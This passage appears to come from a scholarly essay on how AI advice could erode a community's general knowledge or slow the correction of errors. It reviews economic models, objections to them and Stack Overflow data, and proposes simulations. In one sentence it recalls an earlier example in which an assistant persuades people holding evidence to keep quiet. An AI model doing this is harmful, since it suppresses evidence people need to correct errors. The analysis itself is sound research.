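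If *X* falls by half, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With *ε* = 2, people's effort falls only to a half, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. With *ε* = 6, it falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking. When *ε* is above 4, a community with too little general knowledge loses the rest, and a sufficiently accurate AI leads to this collapse however much knowledge the community starts with. When *ε* is below 4, better AI advice still reduces general knowledge but does not make it collapse.

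Under an additional mild assumption, long-run welfare may rise at first as the AI becomes more accurate, but it eventually falls. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator might have to suspend the AI's advice until knowledge recovers and then permanently limit its accuracy. They also find that better sharing of what people learn is always beneficial.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call the danger credible but not inevitable. Their strongest objection is that nobody has measured *ε*. At the boundary value of 4, a 10% cut in the reward for learning would reduce effort by about a third. People who want only a quick answer might respond that strongly, but doctors, lawyers and engineers seem unlikely to, since licensing rules, legal liability and professional pride also give them reasons to learn.

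Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, although AlphaFold's protein structure predictions have added a great deal to biology. The objection is only partly fair, because Acemoglu and colleagues include an extension in which AI adds to general knowledge, and the community then keeps at least some of it. But they hold AI's contribution fixed while its advice improves. If both improve together, as they have recently in mathematics, general knowledge could grow.

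They also object that the model's categories of knowledge never change, that people have raised similar alarms since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and that no company will deliberately make its product less accurate. The comparison with writing is weak, as Kallel and El Louadi partly concede, because writing stores the results of reasoning, whereas an AI can do the reasoning. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins adds that each generation in the model is made up of identical people and never overlaps with the next. Real communities have older members who pass on what they know, which could make knowledge harder to lose.

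The best-known evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats, where researchers can't count it. Kallel and El Louadi suggest a more demanding test. If the model is right, public contributions should decline most in fields where people learn only to get a task done, and AI advice in those fields should eventually get worse.

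This mechanism could slow the correction of errors even if assistants never contradicted anyone. In the earlier example of ten people who might have noticed an outbreak in a large hall, an assistant did harm by persuading those with evidence to keep quiet. Here, people get a good answer and never look for the evidence. However, general knowledge in this model varies only in precision, with no rival theories, so the community can't abandon the right theory for a wrong one.

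### Which models represent correction

AI correction could delay the discovery of an error if an assistant lowers someone's confidence in a minority view and that person then stops producing or sharing evidence for it. The table shows which models include each of these two steps.

| Model | What the AI provides | Can it change people's beliefs? | Can a changed belief stop them from gathering evidence? |
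|---|---|---|---|
| Fazelpour and colleagues | Methods that work for others, or for the user | No | No |
| Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues | A weighted average of opinions | Yes | No, all the evidence arrives at the start |
| Qiu and colleagues | The pooled beliefs of its users | Yes | No, new evidence arrives regardless |
| Peterson | Cheaper access to common knowledge | Yes | Partly, if they no longer think unusual knowledge is worth the cost |
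| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | Advice on the user's own case | Yes, about that case | No, they learn less because they need to learn less |

The averaging models come closest to the first step, since in them people with unusual opinions move toward everyone else. But these people also influence the AI, and through it the majority, whereas an assistant that corrects users on the basis of an established consensus does not change its position each time someone disagrees.

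In the example of four people, setting *ρ* to 1 represents such an assistant, because the AI's output then stays at 0 forever. The group's opinion falls to 0, and the fourth person's evidence has no lasting effect. Weaker reliance on the AI only delays this. If people took 1% of their opinion from the AI in each round, the group's opinion would still halve about every 69 rounds. An assistant fixed on the truth would remove errors just as thoroughly. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues leave out the case where *ρ* equals 1, but other economists have studied it as the problem of "stubborn agents", people who influence others while keeping their own opinions.

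None of the models in the table fully represents the second step, which ended the research in the opening illustration. Researchers could add it by putting an AI assistant into Zollman's simulations and varying how far it moves the simulated researchers toward the majority view and whether it also passes on their results. In some simulations, the simulated researchers would test whichever treatment they believed in. In others, they would divide the work as Kitcher's prize seekers do, so that a change of belief need not end a line of research. The old treatment would have to be the better one in most of the simulations, because most rejected views are wrong. Researchers could then compare how often each community ends up with the better treatment and how many patients get the worse one along the way.
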